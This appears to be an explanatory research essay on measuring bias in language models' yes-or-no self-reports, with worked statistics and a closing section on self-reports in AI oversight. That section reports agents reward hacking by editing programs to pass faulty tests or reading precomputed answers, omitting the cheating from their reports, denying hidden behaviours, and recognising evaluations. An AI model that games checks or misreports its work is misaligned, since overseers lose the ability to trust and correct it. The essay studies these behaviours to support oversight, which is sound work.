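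The closest parallel in a model to a person's low effort is answering immediately instead of writing out its reasoning first. The parallel is not close, because a model does not get tired or bored or want to finish a survey. If answering immediately caused the lean, reasoning would reliably remove it. Reasoning reduced the largest biases but left others in Huang's experiments, improved accuracy by 2 to 11 percent in Sathyanathan and colleagues', and usually increased the lean towards no in Song and colleagues'. Gilbert's idea that people accept a statement in order to understand it could in principle apply to models, but none of these experiments tests it.

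### Which explanation fits which question

When models are asked whether they wrote a pasted text, the best explanation for their lean towards no is that they lack access to that information, since other models judge a text's authorship about as well as the model that wrote it. Training to be cautious may also make them say no more often. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling a model that it had written nine in ten of the texts. A model that was guessing should then mostly say yes, while one trained to be cautious should still hesitate.

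A model may also say yes when asked whether it can do a task because it lacks access to its own abilities and instead answers an easier question, whether the task looks solvable. Training to sound capable or a bias in its own favour would lead to the same overconfidence. Asking the model to estimate another model's success on the same tasks would help separate these explanations, because only an error in judging how hard the tasks are should affect both estimates equally.

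Denials of misconduct depend on the word "you", so word frequency and agreement cannot be the main causes. Current evidence cannot separate the two remaining explanations, trained statements and self-favouring. One could test them by telling Claude that it is Gemini and then asking how often Claude would lie. If the cause is a learned statement about Claude, the model should still deny that Claude would lie, whereas if it is self-favouring, the model should now favour Gemini. The test could not distinguish self-favouring from a learned rule about "I", because both would follow the assigned name.

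Models' answers about their internal states probably have more than one cause, including a trained default in Gemma and, in some smaller models, a shift that also affects answers to unrelated questions. The question's wording and the user's apparent expectations can influence the answer most when the state is weak or absent. A yes to a leading prompt could come from any of these causes.

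## How to test a yes-or-no self-report for bias

Suppose a school wants to know how much it can trust a chatbot's answer to "Did you write this essay?" It collects 200 essays of similar length on similar subjects. The chatbot wrote 100 of them, and students wrote the rest before the chatbot existed, so the students' essays can serve as foils, for which the correct answer is no. The school asks about each essay in a new conversation so that no answer can influence the next. This example is invented, but survey researchers devised several of the checks the school runs. Others have tried most of the checks on models, though often on subjects other than the model itself.

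| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost | Tried on models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite question | A lean towards yes or no | Trained or flattering claims, which stay consistent | Twice the questions | Yes, mainly on opinions and moral dilemmas |
| Known true and false cases | Claiming too much or too little | The reason for it | Collecting matched cases | Yes, on authorship and knowledge |
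| Swapped answer order and labels | A preference for a word or a position | Any bias tied to the claim itself | Two to four times the questions | Yes, on authorship and dilemmas |
| Matched control questions | A push that affects any uncertain question | The cause of what remains | A pilot study to find them | In part; matching for confidence is still a proposal |
| Same question about other models | Self-favouring, trained self-descriptions | Errors about all models alike | One more set of questions | Yes, on conduct and injected concepts |
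| Choice between two named options | Claims that depend on saying yes | Misleading cues, such as quality | Running both orders | Yes, on authorship and conduct |
| Free text, classified afterwards | Effects of the answers on offer | Trained statements | A second model and some checking by hand | On dilemmas; a proposal for authorship |
| Logit differences | Shifts too small to change an answer | The cause of the shift | Access to the model's scores | Yes, on facts and injected concepts |

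### Ask the opposite question

The school asks about every essay twice, in separate conversations. The chatbot says yes 70 percent of the time to "Did you write this?" and 60 percent of the time to "Did someone else write this?" Every essay has exactly one author, so the two rates would add up to 100 percent if the answers were consistent, but they add up to 130 percent.

Let a be the share of essays that the chatbot would claim if it had no lean, and b the amount that a lean towards yes adds to each yes rate. Then

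yes to "Did you write this?" = a + b,
yes to "Did someone else write this?" = (1 − a) + b.

Subtracting one line from the other removes b, and adding them removes a:

a = (0.70 + 1 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.55,
b = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / 2 = 0.15.

The content estimate, a, is 55 percent, and the yes-lean, b, is 15 percentage points. Hill and Roberts used the same method to separate belief from acquiescence in people. Huang's measure, called pull, is twice b.

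The calculation assumes that the lean is equally strong in both questions. If it added 25 points to "Did you write this?" and only 5 to "Did someone else write this?", a chatbot that would claim 45 percent of the essays without the lean would produce the same yes rates. The content estimate is wrong by half the difference between the two leans, which here is 10 points, enough to turn a minority into a majority.

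Equal leans are also impossible near the ends of the scale, since a yes rate of 98 percent cannot rise by 15 points. There it makes more sense to assume that the lean adds a constant to the logit difference. The school would convert each rate p to ln(p / (1 − p)), take half the difference between the two results and convert that back to a percentage. For yes rates of 70 and 60 percent, both methods give a content estimate of about 55 percent. For rates of 98 and 30 percent, the simple formula gives 84 percent and the logit version gives 91 percent.

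A chatbot that misreads negations can appear to have a yes-lean when it has none. Suppose a chatbot with no lean would claim to have written 80 percent of a set of essays, and the opposite question is "Is it false that you wrote this?" If the chatbot overlooks the negation half the time, its yes rate for that question is halfway between the correct 20 percent and the mistaken 80, which is 50 percent. With yes rates of 80 and 50 percent, the formulas give a content estimate of 65 percent and a yes-lean of 15 points, when the correct values are 80 percent and zero.

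When the same chatbot claims only 20 percent of a set of essays as its own, this error makes the formulas give a lean of 15 points towards no. If the apparent lean changes direction between texts that a model claims and texts that it disowns, the negation is a likely cause.

Some models handle negation worse than others. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In every model, a simple classifier could tell from the internal activity whether a negated statement was true, with almost no errors. Several models still answered badly before post-training, but post-training corrected their answers. Assistants may therefore handle a plain "not", but testers can check a particular one with a few negated statements that they already know to be true or false. It is best to avoid questions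 that begin "Didn't you", because of the ambiguity that Braun describes.

"Did someone else write this?" contains no negation, but it is the exact opposite of "Did you write this?" only when the text has a single author. If a student had rewritten the chatbot's draft, the chatbot could fairly answer yes to both questions.

The choice of opposite can change the result even when the grammar is simple. For three configurations, Huang replaced the whole question with one about the alternative course of action, rather than just changing "approve" to "oppose". GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for affirming with neutral labels then fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero. A bias towards "no" also appeared in the ordinary yes-or-no format, which had shown almost none before. These changes weaken the case for treating the +0.42 as a general trait of the model, and they give the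 school good reason to write at least two different opposites and check whether they produce similar results.

### Use cases with known answers

Without its bias, the chatbot would claim to have written about 55 percent of the essays. To learn whether it claims the right ones, the school can group its answers by who actually wrote each essay.

| Author (imaginary data) | Yes to "Did you write this?" | Yes to "Did someone else write this?" | Content estimate | Yes-lean |
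|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (100 essays) | 82% | 48% | 67% | 15 points |
| Students (100 essays) | 58% | 72% | 43% | 15 points |

The bias has the same size and direction in both groups, so there is no sign that the chatbot misreads the opposite question. For "Did you write this?", the hit rate is 82 percent and the false-alarm rate is 58 percent, which gives a d′ of 0.71 and a criterion of −0.56. The chatbot can partly distinguish the two groups, but it is strongly biased towards saying it wrote an essay.

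These figures come from a limited number of essays. The gap of 24 points between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 36 points. For the yes-lean, with yes rates p and q on n essays, the standard error is roughly

½ × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n].

With 200 essays, the standard error is 0.024, so the interval for the lean runs from about 10 to 20 points. With 20 essays, it would run from about 0 to 30. The formula assumes that the answers to the two questions are independent. The bootstrap is safer because it doesn't need that assumption. It draws whole essays at random from the collection many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the lean each time.

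Asking about the same 20 essays ten times each wouldn't give the precision of 200 essays. When Huang repeated requests for numerical ratings, 40 percent of them got the same number every time, even though the models' outputs were sampled with some randomness. He therefore based his margins of error on the 18 dilemmas rather than the 1.35 million trials. In his simulations, 95 percent intervals built this way contained the true value about 90 percent of the time, so a lean that only just differs from zero deserves some doubt.

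The two groups of essays should differ in authorship and as little else as possible. St. Amand and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that good writing and stray formatting can both affect a model's answer.

Cases can also be too easy. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether they had been shown an item or had imagined it, and every model labelled all the imagined items correctly. Differences in d′ between the models therefore came entirely from their false alarms. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to the count of yes answers and 1 to the total, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 99.5 percent. This makes d′ computable but adds no information about which model is better at telling the cases apart.

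Graded cases avoid the problem. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, plots the share of yes answers against the strength of the evidence. The steepness of the curve corresponds to d′, and the point where the answers change from no to yes corresponds to the criterion. The school could build such a curve from essays in which the chatbot wrote none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the sentences, though it would have to ask something like "Did you write most of this?"

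At the other extreme, a model may deny nearly everything. In a pilot study for Laubrock's experiments, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to say whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. With any of five prompts, GPT-5.4 called at most 7 percent of its own messages AI, and Opus at most 14 percent. Yet Opus's confidence ratings were higher on the AI side for a random AI message than for a random human one between 69 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt, where guessing would give 50. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, a rating scale may therefore show distinctions that its yes-or-no answers don't.

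The school must also decide whether to tell the chatbot what share of the essays it wrote. Varying the stated share helps to tell guessing from a trained denial. If the chatbot is told nine in ten instead of half, its odds of answering yes should rise ninefold. When Laubrock stated different shares of AI texts, the untuned models adjusted their odds too little and most of the post-trained ones too much. So a swing towards yes would not show that the chatbot was weighing the stated share sensibly against the evidence in the essay.

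### Swap the order and the labels

When a question lists two answers, a model can favour one because of its position. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) asked models which of two stories contained a hidden word. With the stories presented in only one order, DeepSeek picked "Story 1" 76 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 72 percent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. They chose the first text between 11 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the run, and in the median run the order alone decided 40 percent of the items. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results cancels this preference, because a model that always picks the first text scores 50 percent.

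The school gives half its essays the instruction "Answer yes or no" and the other half "Answer no or yes". The yes-lean is 19 points when "yes" comes first and 11 points when "no" comes first. Half the difference, 4 points, is the estimated effect of position, but its interval runs from about −1 to 9, so the school can't be sure that position matters.

It then repeats the questions with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and swaps the letters for half the essays. The chatbot now affirms 60 percent of the time that it wrote the essay and 50 percent of the time that someone else did. The content estimate is still 55 percent, but the lean has dropped from 15 points to 5, with an interval of about 0 to 10. Most of the lean apparently came from a preference for the word "yes". The remaining 5 points may reflect a preference for affirming, or chance.

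Unusual labels can make answers harder to process, because a program has to read thousands of them. When Huang used plus and minus signs, a strict program recognised only 12 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, because the model had added formatting characters to the signs. A program that allowed for these characters recognised 97.5 percent. Discarding unreadable answers can bias the results, since they may not be a random sample. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, the strict program could read between 44 and 78 percent of the yes-or-no answers, depending on the version of the question.

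### Ask control questions of the same difficulty

To find out whether the bias is specific to questions about authorship, the school needs a control question that leaves the chatbot about as unsure as the original does and has an answer the school can check. "Is the Earth flat?" would be a poor control because the chatbot is so sure of the answer that a bias is unlikely to change it. Godet made the same objection to Lindsey's controls.

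The length of an essay fits these requirements. The school finds that half the essays in each group have more than 480 words, and asks "Is this essay longer than 480 words?" and "Is this essay 480 words or shorter?" A language model can estimate length from the text, but usually not exactly. The chatbot says yes 61 percent of the time to "longer" and 59 percent of the time to "480 words or shorter", a lean of 10 points. The lean for authorship is 5 points higher, with an interval of about −2 to 12 for the difference. Most of the chatbot's lean may therefore be unrelated to authorship. If the school had tested only "Did you write this?", it might have attributed the whole lean to a bias toward claiming authorship.

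To find such a control question, the school has to test several candidates and keep those with similar yes rates, or similar logit differences if it can access them.

Another control keeps the wording but changes what the question is about. Besides "Is this response your original output?", St. Amand and colleagues asked "Does this response meet your own standards of quality?" If a model answers yes to both questions about the same texts, it may be judging quality in each case. Between models, differences in quality scores accounted for 4 to 75 percent of the differences in recognition scores, depending on the type of text. This link is less consistent than when models compare two texts, but answers about single texts are also closer to chance, which weakens any correlation.

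### Ask about other models

So far, the chatbot has shown some ability to tell its own essays from the students'. It could be recognising its own writing, or only AI writing in general. The school therefore asks, in a prompt of the same length, "Did an AI model write this?" The chatbot says yes to 84 percent of its own essays and 59 percent of the students'. That gap is 25 points, compared with 24 for the question about itself, so asking about "you" did not help the chatbot tell the essays apart.

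As a check, the school has another company's model write 100 essays on the same subjects. The chatbot says it wrote 79 percent of them, compared with 82 percent of its own. The 3-point difference has a confidence interval of about −8 to 14, which is consistent with a little self-recognition but isn't evidence of it. The chatbot seems to answer yes when an essay sounds like AI, and a test that compared its essays only with human ones would have missed that.

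Even if the chatbot had recognised its own essays, the school could have called this privileged access only if a different model did worse on the same essays. Such checks matter in practice because most of the positive correlations in Blandfort and Pawar's data failed at least one of their controls.

### Name both options, or name none

A choice between two named options removes "yes" from the answer. The school shows the chatbot one of its own essays beside a student's and asks which of the two it wrote, in both orders. From the single-essay answers, signal detection theory predicts that the chatbot will be right in a share of pairs equal to

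Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of the standard normal distribution that lies below x. A d′ of 0.71 gives 69 percent. The school finds 71 percent, close enough to suggest that both formats draw on the same ability. When the other essay comes from the other company's model, the chatbot is right 53 percent of the time, about what guessing would give.

A forced choice between two texts can't show how readily a model says it wrote a text, because the model has to pick one of them. Cues such as the quality of the writing can still mislead it.

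The equivalent for conduct is to describe two situations and ask the model in which one it would misbehave more often. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, these answers had an average correlation of +0.22 with the models' behaviour, compared with +0.04 when the models had to state a rate. The gain was clearest where models had denied any misconduct, presumably because they could compare the situations without admitting to a particular rate. But the answers only rank the situations and don't show how common misconduct is in any of them. The format also lost its advantage once the models could see the exact test items.

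An open question also removes the claim that the chatbot could agree with. The school asks "Who do you think wrote this essay?" and has a second model sort the replies. The chatbot names itself as the author of 9 of its own 100 essays and 4 of the students'. It often answers that an AI wrote the essay, without saying which one. So the chatbot seldom claims authorship on its own, and mostly does so when a question suggests it.

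Huang's work on moral dilemmas gives some confidence in the sorting. Swapping the order of the options shown to the classifying model changed none of 2,257 decisions. The sorting is less reliable at judging whether a reply commits to an answer. Huang classified 120 replies himself, chosen to include many difficult ones, without seeing the models' labels. On whether a reply committed to a decision, he agreed with one classifying model in 88 percent of cases and with the other in 78 percent. The school should therefore count "I have no way of knowing" as a separate result, not as a yes or a no. The method is still a proposal for questions about authorship, where hedged replies are likely to be more common than they were for dilemmas. About 97 percent of the dilemma replies committed to a decision.

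### Look at the scores behind the answers

If a model's raw scores are available, the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" can separate the two groups even if the model says no to all 200 essays. For *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova combined the scores for "Yes" with and without a leading space, because a model treats these as separate tokens and using only one can give the wrong difference.

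Developers of commercial models often don't disclose these scores. If a model reasons before it answers, the tester also has to average the scores over several runs.

The school obtains the scores for "Did you write this?", and the average difference over its 200 essays is +0.9. In a set where half the true answers are yes, an average well above zero is another sign of the lean toward yes. The average can also be used to remove that lean in a simple way.

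### What a correction can and cannot restore

If the school subtracts 0.9 from every logit difference, the hit rate falls from 82 to about 64 percent and the false-alarm rate from 58 to about 36 percent. This removes the bias toward yes but raises accuracy only from 62 to 64 percent. On a balanced set, moving the threshold can raise accuracy to at most Φ(d′ / 2), which is 64 percent for the d′ of 0.71 here and would be 50 percent, or chance, if d′ were zero.

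Correcting for bias helps much more when a model can answer the questions but strongly favors one answer. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the method in *RBCorr*, which subtracts the average score for each answer, raised the accuracy of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B from 59 to 88 percent. About 100 questions with known answers were enough to estimate the adjustment. The tuned version had little bias on general-knowledge questions, and the correction did not change its accuracy on them.

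Shifting the threshold can't correct answers that rank the cases in the wrong order. In Laubrock's pilot study, GPT-5.4 mini rated a random AI message above a random human one only 20 to 34 percent of the time. A bias toward yes or no affects all the texts alike, so it can't change their order. The model must have been using misleading cues.

Corrections also transfer poorly to new settings. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections fitted in one setting to another that differed in only one respect. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of the benefit, in both bias and accuracy, of a correction fitted in the new setting. Transfers to a different set of questions succeeded 22 percent of the time, and transfers to a different model or prompt succeeded 10 percent of the time, even though the models always belonged to the same family. Huang likewise concludes that no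 fixed discount can correct the score from a single form of a question.

Correcting a model by training can fail in the same way. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments to a model's training, each about whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The model then judged newspaper articles and textbook summaries more accurately, but it now tended to mistake human chat messages for AI ones and AI ones for human, apparently because some feature that indicates AI writing in news indicates human writing in chat.

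The school might settle for less and ask only what share of a new batch of essays the chatbot wrote, without judging any single one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for a similar task, in which one model grades another's answers. In terms of the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, it is

estimated share = (yes rate − f) / (h − f).

Suppose the chatbot says yes to 64 percent of 200 new essays. The estimate is (0.64 − 0.58) / (0.82 − 0.58), or 25 percent. But dividing by 0.24 magnifies any error in the numerator about fourfold. An interval that allows for chance in both the new essays and the original 200 runs from zero to about 67 percent, which is too wide to be of much use to the school.

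The formula also assumes that h and f are the same for the new essays as for the old ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, though again for models that grade answers and not for self-reports. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, h − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, using the same h and f for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

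The school faces the same risk if the new batch consists of lab reports. If the chatbot's false-alarm rate for lab reports were 50 percent instead of 58 percent, the same 64 percent of yes answers would mean that it had written 44 percent of the reports, not 25 percent. The school would have to measure both rates again on lab reports with known authors.

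## What self-reports can contribute to oversight

The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Overseers can also question the model at each stage. An auditor may ask whether it has a hidden objective or thinks the conversation is a test. A company may ask an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) whether it did what the user wanted. Some developers also interview models about their welfare.

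### Asking an agent about its own work

METR, which tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, tried such a question on OpenAI's o3. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored. In one case it had to write a fast program, and its program looked up the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025).

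Answering "no" is an admission here. A bias towards answering "no" would produce the same ten answers, but on some other tasks o3 reliably answered "yes" after reward hacking, so the hit rate varied greatly between tasks. All ten "no" answers also concern a single plan, which makes them closer to one case than to ten. METR's post doesn't include answers from honest runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

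Asking before the task seems less useful. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave 200 written dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol, which never chose the dishonest or harmful shortcut. The model then worked on 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass every test. In 103 of 120 attempts, it cheated by changing its program to pass the faulty test.

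Five of the seven models in the study cheated, in 467 attempts altogether. In 97 percent of these attempts, the model's reasoning recognised the conflict between the test and the instructions, but only 30 percent of the final reports explained it clearly. The share ranged from none of 120 reports for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 70 of 83 for Kimi K3. Nobody asked the models directly whether they had cheated, and doing so might have drawn more admissions. Still, the absence of an admission in a report is much weaker evidence against cheating for Gemini than for Kimi.

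Some of the models may not have considered their actions cheating. When Ozer and Nti told them to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, none of the seven cheated in 280 attempts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 291 of the 681 runs that two judges labelled as reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. An agent that treats a shortcut as good work could answer no to "Did you cheat?" without contradicting its own reasoning. This can't explain every case, because in about a third of Ozer and Nti's cheating attempts the model called its approach a hack or cheating in its reasoning. The answer to a question about a specific act, such as "Does your program treat any test input as a special case?", depends less on what the model counts as cheating.

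Unprompted admissions are too rare to be the main way to find misconduct. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked for runs in which agents reached an answer without doing the work. Explicit admissions were the rarest kind of evidence, so most verdicts depended on an outside judge.

### What a yes is worth

Suppose that an agent breaks a rule in 5 percent of its runs, and the overseer asks after every run whether it did. Bayes' rule combines this base rate, b, with the hit rate, h, and the false-alarm rate, f:

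P(misconduct after a yes) = b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

P(misconduct after a no) = b × (1 − h) / [b × (1 − h) + (1 − b) × (1 − f)]

If 100 of 2,000 runs contain misconduct, an agreeable model with an 80 percent hit rate and a 30 percent false-alarm rate answers yes after 80 of those 100 runs and 570 of the 1,900 without misconduct. Only 80 of its 650 yes answers, or 12 percent, are true. A denial-prone model with a 20 percent hit rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate answers yes after 20 runs with misconduct and 19 without, so 51 percent of its yes answers are true.

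A no, by contrast, is more informative when it comes from the agreeable model. That model answers no 1,350 times, and only 20 of those runs, or 1.5 percent, contain misconduct. The denial-prone model answers no 1,961 times, and 80 of those runs, or 4 percent, contain misconduct, which is only slightly below the 5 percent rate across all runs.

A yes multiplies the odds of misconduct by h / f, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 20 for the denial-prone model and 2.7 for the agreeable one. A no multiplies them by (1 − h) / (1 − f), which is 0.81 for the denial-prone model and 0.29 for the agreeable one. An answer is strong evidence when the model would seldom give it if it were false. A denial-prone model seldom admits to something it didn't do, but it usually denies misconduct whether or not it happened. The two models differ mainly in how readily they say yes. They are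 about equally good at telling misconduct from honest work, with a d′ of about 1.5 for the denial-prone model and 1.4 for the agreeable one.

Which model is more useful depends on how many runs the overseer can investigate. An overseer who follows up every yes would investigate 650 runs to find 80 of the 100 cases with the agreeable model, and 39 runs to find 20 with the denial-prone model.

The base rate matters just as much, and it can vary widely between tasks. METR found that an early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7 percent of runs across one set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. At a base rate of 0.7 percent, a yes from the denial-prone model would raise the probability of misconduct to 12 percent rather than 51 percent.

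Small errors in estimating a low false-alarm rate also have a large effect. An overseer who sees no false alarms in 100 honest runs can't rule out a true rate of 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the rate is 3 percent instead of 1 percent, a yes from the denial-prone model has a 26 percent chance of being true at the original base rate.

### Training models to confess

In December 2025 OpenAI introduced a way of training models to admit misconduct. After a version of GPT-5 has answered a request, it receives a second prompt for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. The model earns a separate reward that depends only on the confession's honesty. If it cheated, it keeps the reward for its answer and can earn another by admitting that it cheated.

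Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. On a hard programming task, cheating may be more likely to earn a reward than an honest attempt. But once the model has cheated, showing where it did so is easier than constructing a convincing denial, and the grader can easily check the confession. In one experiment, they used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths and learned to fool the grader by adding false word counts. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, reaching nearly 100 percent accuracy.

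The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* gives a false-negative rate of 4.4 percent. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* explains that this is the probability that the model both broke a rule and failed to confess. The share of violations that it failed to confess can be higher. If the model broke a rule in 20 percent of cases, for example, that share would be 22 percent.

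*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives enough detail for a fuller calculation on five tests of hallucination, in which a model states made-up facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2 percent of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9 percent. It falsely admitted a hallucination in 11 percent, and in 42.2 percent it neither hallucinated nor confessed. The four figures leave about 5 percent of cases unexplained. Setting those aside,

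hit rate = 39.2 / (39.2 + 2.9) = 93 percent,
false-alarm rate = 11 / (11 + 42.2) = 21 percent.

The tests were designed to provoke hallucinations, and the model hallucinated in about 44 percent of cases. At that base rate, 78 percent of its admissions were true. The table applies the same error rates to a hypothetical case in which only 5 percent of answers contain a hallucination.

| Respondent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
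|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable model (invented) | 80% | 30% | 12% | 1.5% |
| Denial-prone model (invented) | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 trained to confess, hallucination tests | 93% | 21% | 19% | 0.5% |

On these tests, the trained model resembles the agreeable one, so its denials would be strong evidence, but four in five of its admissions would be false alarms.

Training a model to confess could make it more likely to admit to anything. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training and found little change in cases without misconduct. In cases with misconduct, the model more often admitted failures it had previously said it was unsure about. The training therefore seems to have done more than make the model more likely to say yes regardless of misconduct. But the results varied between tests, and the confessions appeared to get worse on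 a test of deliberate underperformance. On that test, the model usually admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

Models are also less likely to confess when they have misunderstood an instruction than when they have deliberately broken it, and a model may answer the overseer's questions honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody asked about. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's, so it is unclear whether confessions draw on privileged access or on a careful reading of the transcript.

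Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that a much simpler kind of training could carry over to new situations. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They later gave it long tasks whose instructions included a hidden objective, and asked whether it had one. The model always denied it before the training and nearly always admitted it afterwards, with false admissions in at most 1 percent of cases.

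The model seems to have learned more than the wording of an admission, because most of the benefit disappeared when the training examples contained admissions that were correct but contradicted what the model appeared to believe. But the model could read its hidden objectives in its instructions. A model may be unable to describe a goal it picked up gradually during training, even if it is willing to confess.

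Training can also make models less likely to admit hidden behaviours (*AuditBench*, 2026). In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models that acknowledged a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it when asked. Three automated lie detectors that did not read the reasoning had median accuracies between 50 and 65 percent on these models, where guessing would give 50. A fourth, which read the reasoning, reached 82 percent, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the behaviour. The researchers conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

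*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could lose their value if developers use them to train away misconduct. Such training favours models that behave well and confess honestly, but also models that misbehave and lie about it.

False admissions also lead to penalties for honest work when self-reports are used in training. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compared two penalties for suspected cheating during the training of a coding model, one based on the model's self-reports and the other on a detector trained on behaviour. At one setting, both kept cheating to about 1 percent. But honest, successful runs received an average cheating score of 0.30 from the self-reports, compared with 0.007 from the detector.

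*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest self-reporting into an additional set of weights, which stays switched off while the main model works, so that this training doesn't change the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Asking whether a situation is a test

A safety test reveals little about ordinary use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Evaluators therefore show a model a conversation, often one of its own, and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This question is partly about the model's situation and partly about the text.

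Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, put such questions to 12 models. Depending on the model, a random test conversation scored higher than a random real one between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the models can tell the two apart fairly well. This measure ignores any overall tendency to answer "test", which was strong. In a separate comparison, six models labelled real programming conversations as tests about half the time.

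On some of the test sets, three leading models answered "test" more than 83 percent of the time. If the hit rate is 83 percent and the false-alarm rate is 50 percent, a "test" answer multiplies the odds that the model is being tested by only 1.7. This figure is rough because the two rates come from different groups of models and different questions.

The wording again made a large difference. When asked about the likely motivation behind a conversation, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5 percent of the conversations from two test sets as tests. When asked where the conversations came from, it labelled more than 89 percent of them as tests. The researchers also point out that nobody has checked whether models answer these questions honestly.

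Acquiescence bias is less of a problem when evaluators compare models' answers about real and simulated sessions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used records of the UK AI Security Institute's real use of a coding agent to recreate the same tasks in a simulation. When asked afterwards, the models described the real and simulated sessions as tests at similar rates. An evaluator who had asked only about the simulated sessions might have concluded that the models had recognized the simulation. The rates remained high for simulated tasks that gave models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, perhaps because the tasks themselves were unusual.

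Evaluators also count how often models mention a test without being asked. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36 percent of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 17 percent for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. The lower figure doesn't show that Opus was less aware of the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, notes that a model's failure to mention a test is no evidence that it was unaware of one.

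It is also unclear how much a yes should worry an evaluator. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But it also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

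### Welfare interviews

Researchers use welfare interviews to investigate whether a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in 2023 that self-reports could become evidence on this question. Developers would first train models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, then ask them questions that researchers can't. Anthropic has published welfare assessments of its models since 2025, and Eleos AI, an AI welfare research organisation, interviewed Claude Opus 4 for the first of them.

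In some later assessments, Anthropic asks models to rate their own sentiment on a numerical scale. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings in eight small and medium-sized models. They identified patterns in the models' activity associated with happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness, and asked the models to rate these states from 0 to 9 during conversations. They found that asking about a state disturbs it, and that the ratings were not specific. A state's rating was most closely associated with the pattern for that state in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model.

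When Martorell and Bianchi strengthened or weakened the pattern for a state, however, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. The ratings apparently depend on something in the models' activity, but a high rating for happiness does not measure happiness.

Researchers can't apply Bayes' rule to these interviews, because they have no cases in which they know whether a model is suffering, so they can't calculate a hit rate or false-alarm rate. Perez and Long's proposal depends on honesty and self-knowledge carrying over from questions with known answers to questions without them. The evidence for that is mixed. Training GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors also led it to admit hidden objectives, but when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the gains in self-prediction did not transfer broadly to other behaviours.

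Developers can also train a model to deny having inner states, which makes its denials uninformative. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues, by analogy with emergent misalignment, that such training could make models less honest about other things. The argument assumes that the denials misrepresent the model's states, but researchers conduct welfare interviews partly to find out whether they do.

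### Conditions for relying on an answer

The main argument for asking agents about their work is that it saves time. A question takes seconds, while a person may need hours to read through a long run, and a detailed admission can show the investigator where to look. The main argument against it is that a model may give the answer its developers trained it to give, or describe how AI systems usually behave. Overseers can use the answers without first settling which of these is happening. If an answer reflects only training or a general idea of AI systems, it won't depend on what the agent did in a particular run, so the hit rate will be about the same as the false-alarm rate.

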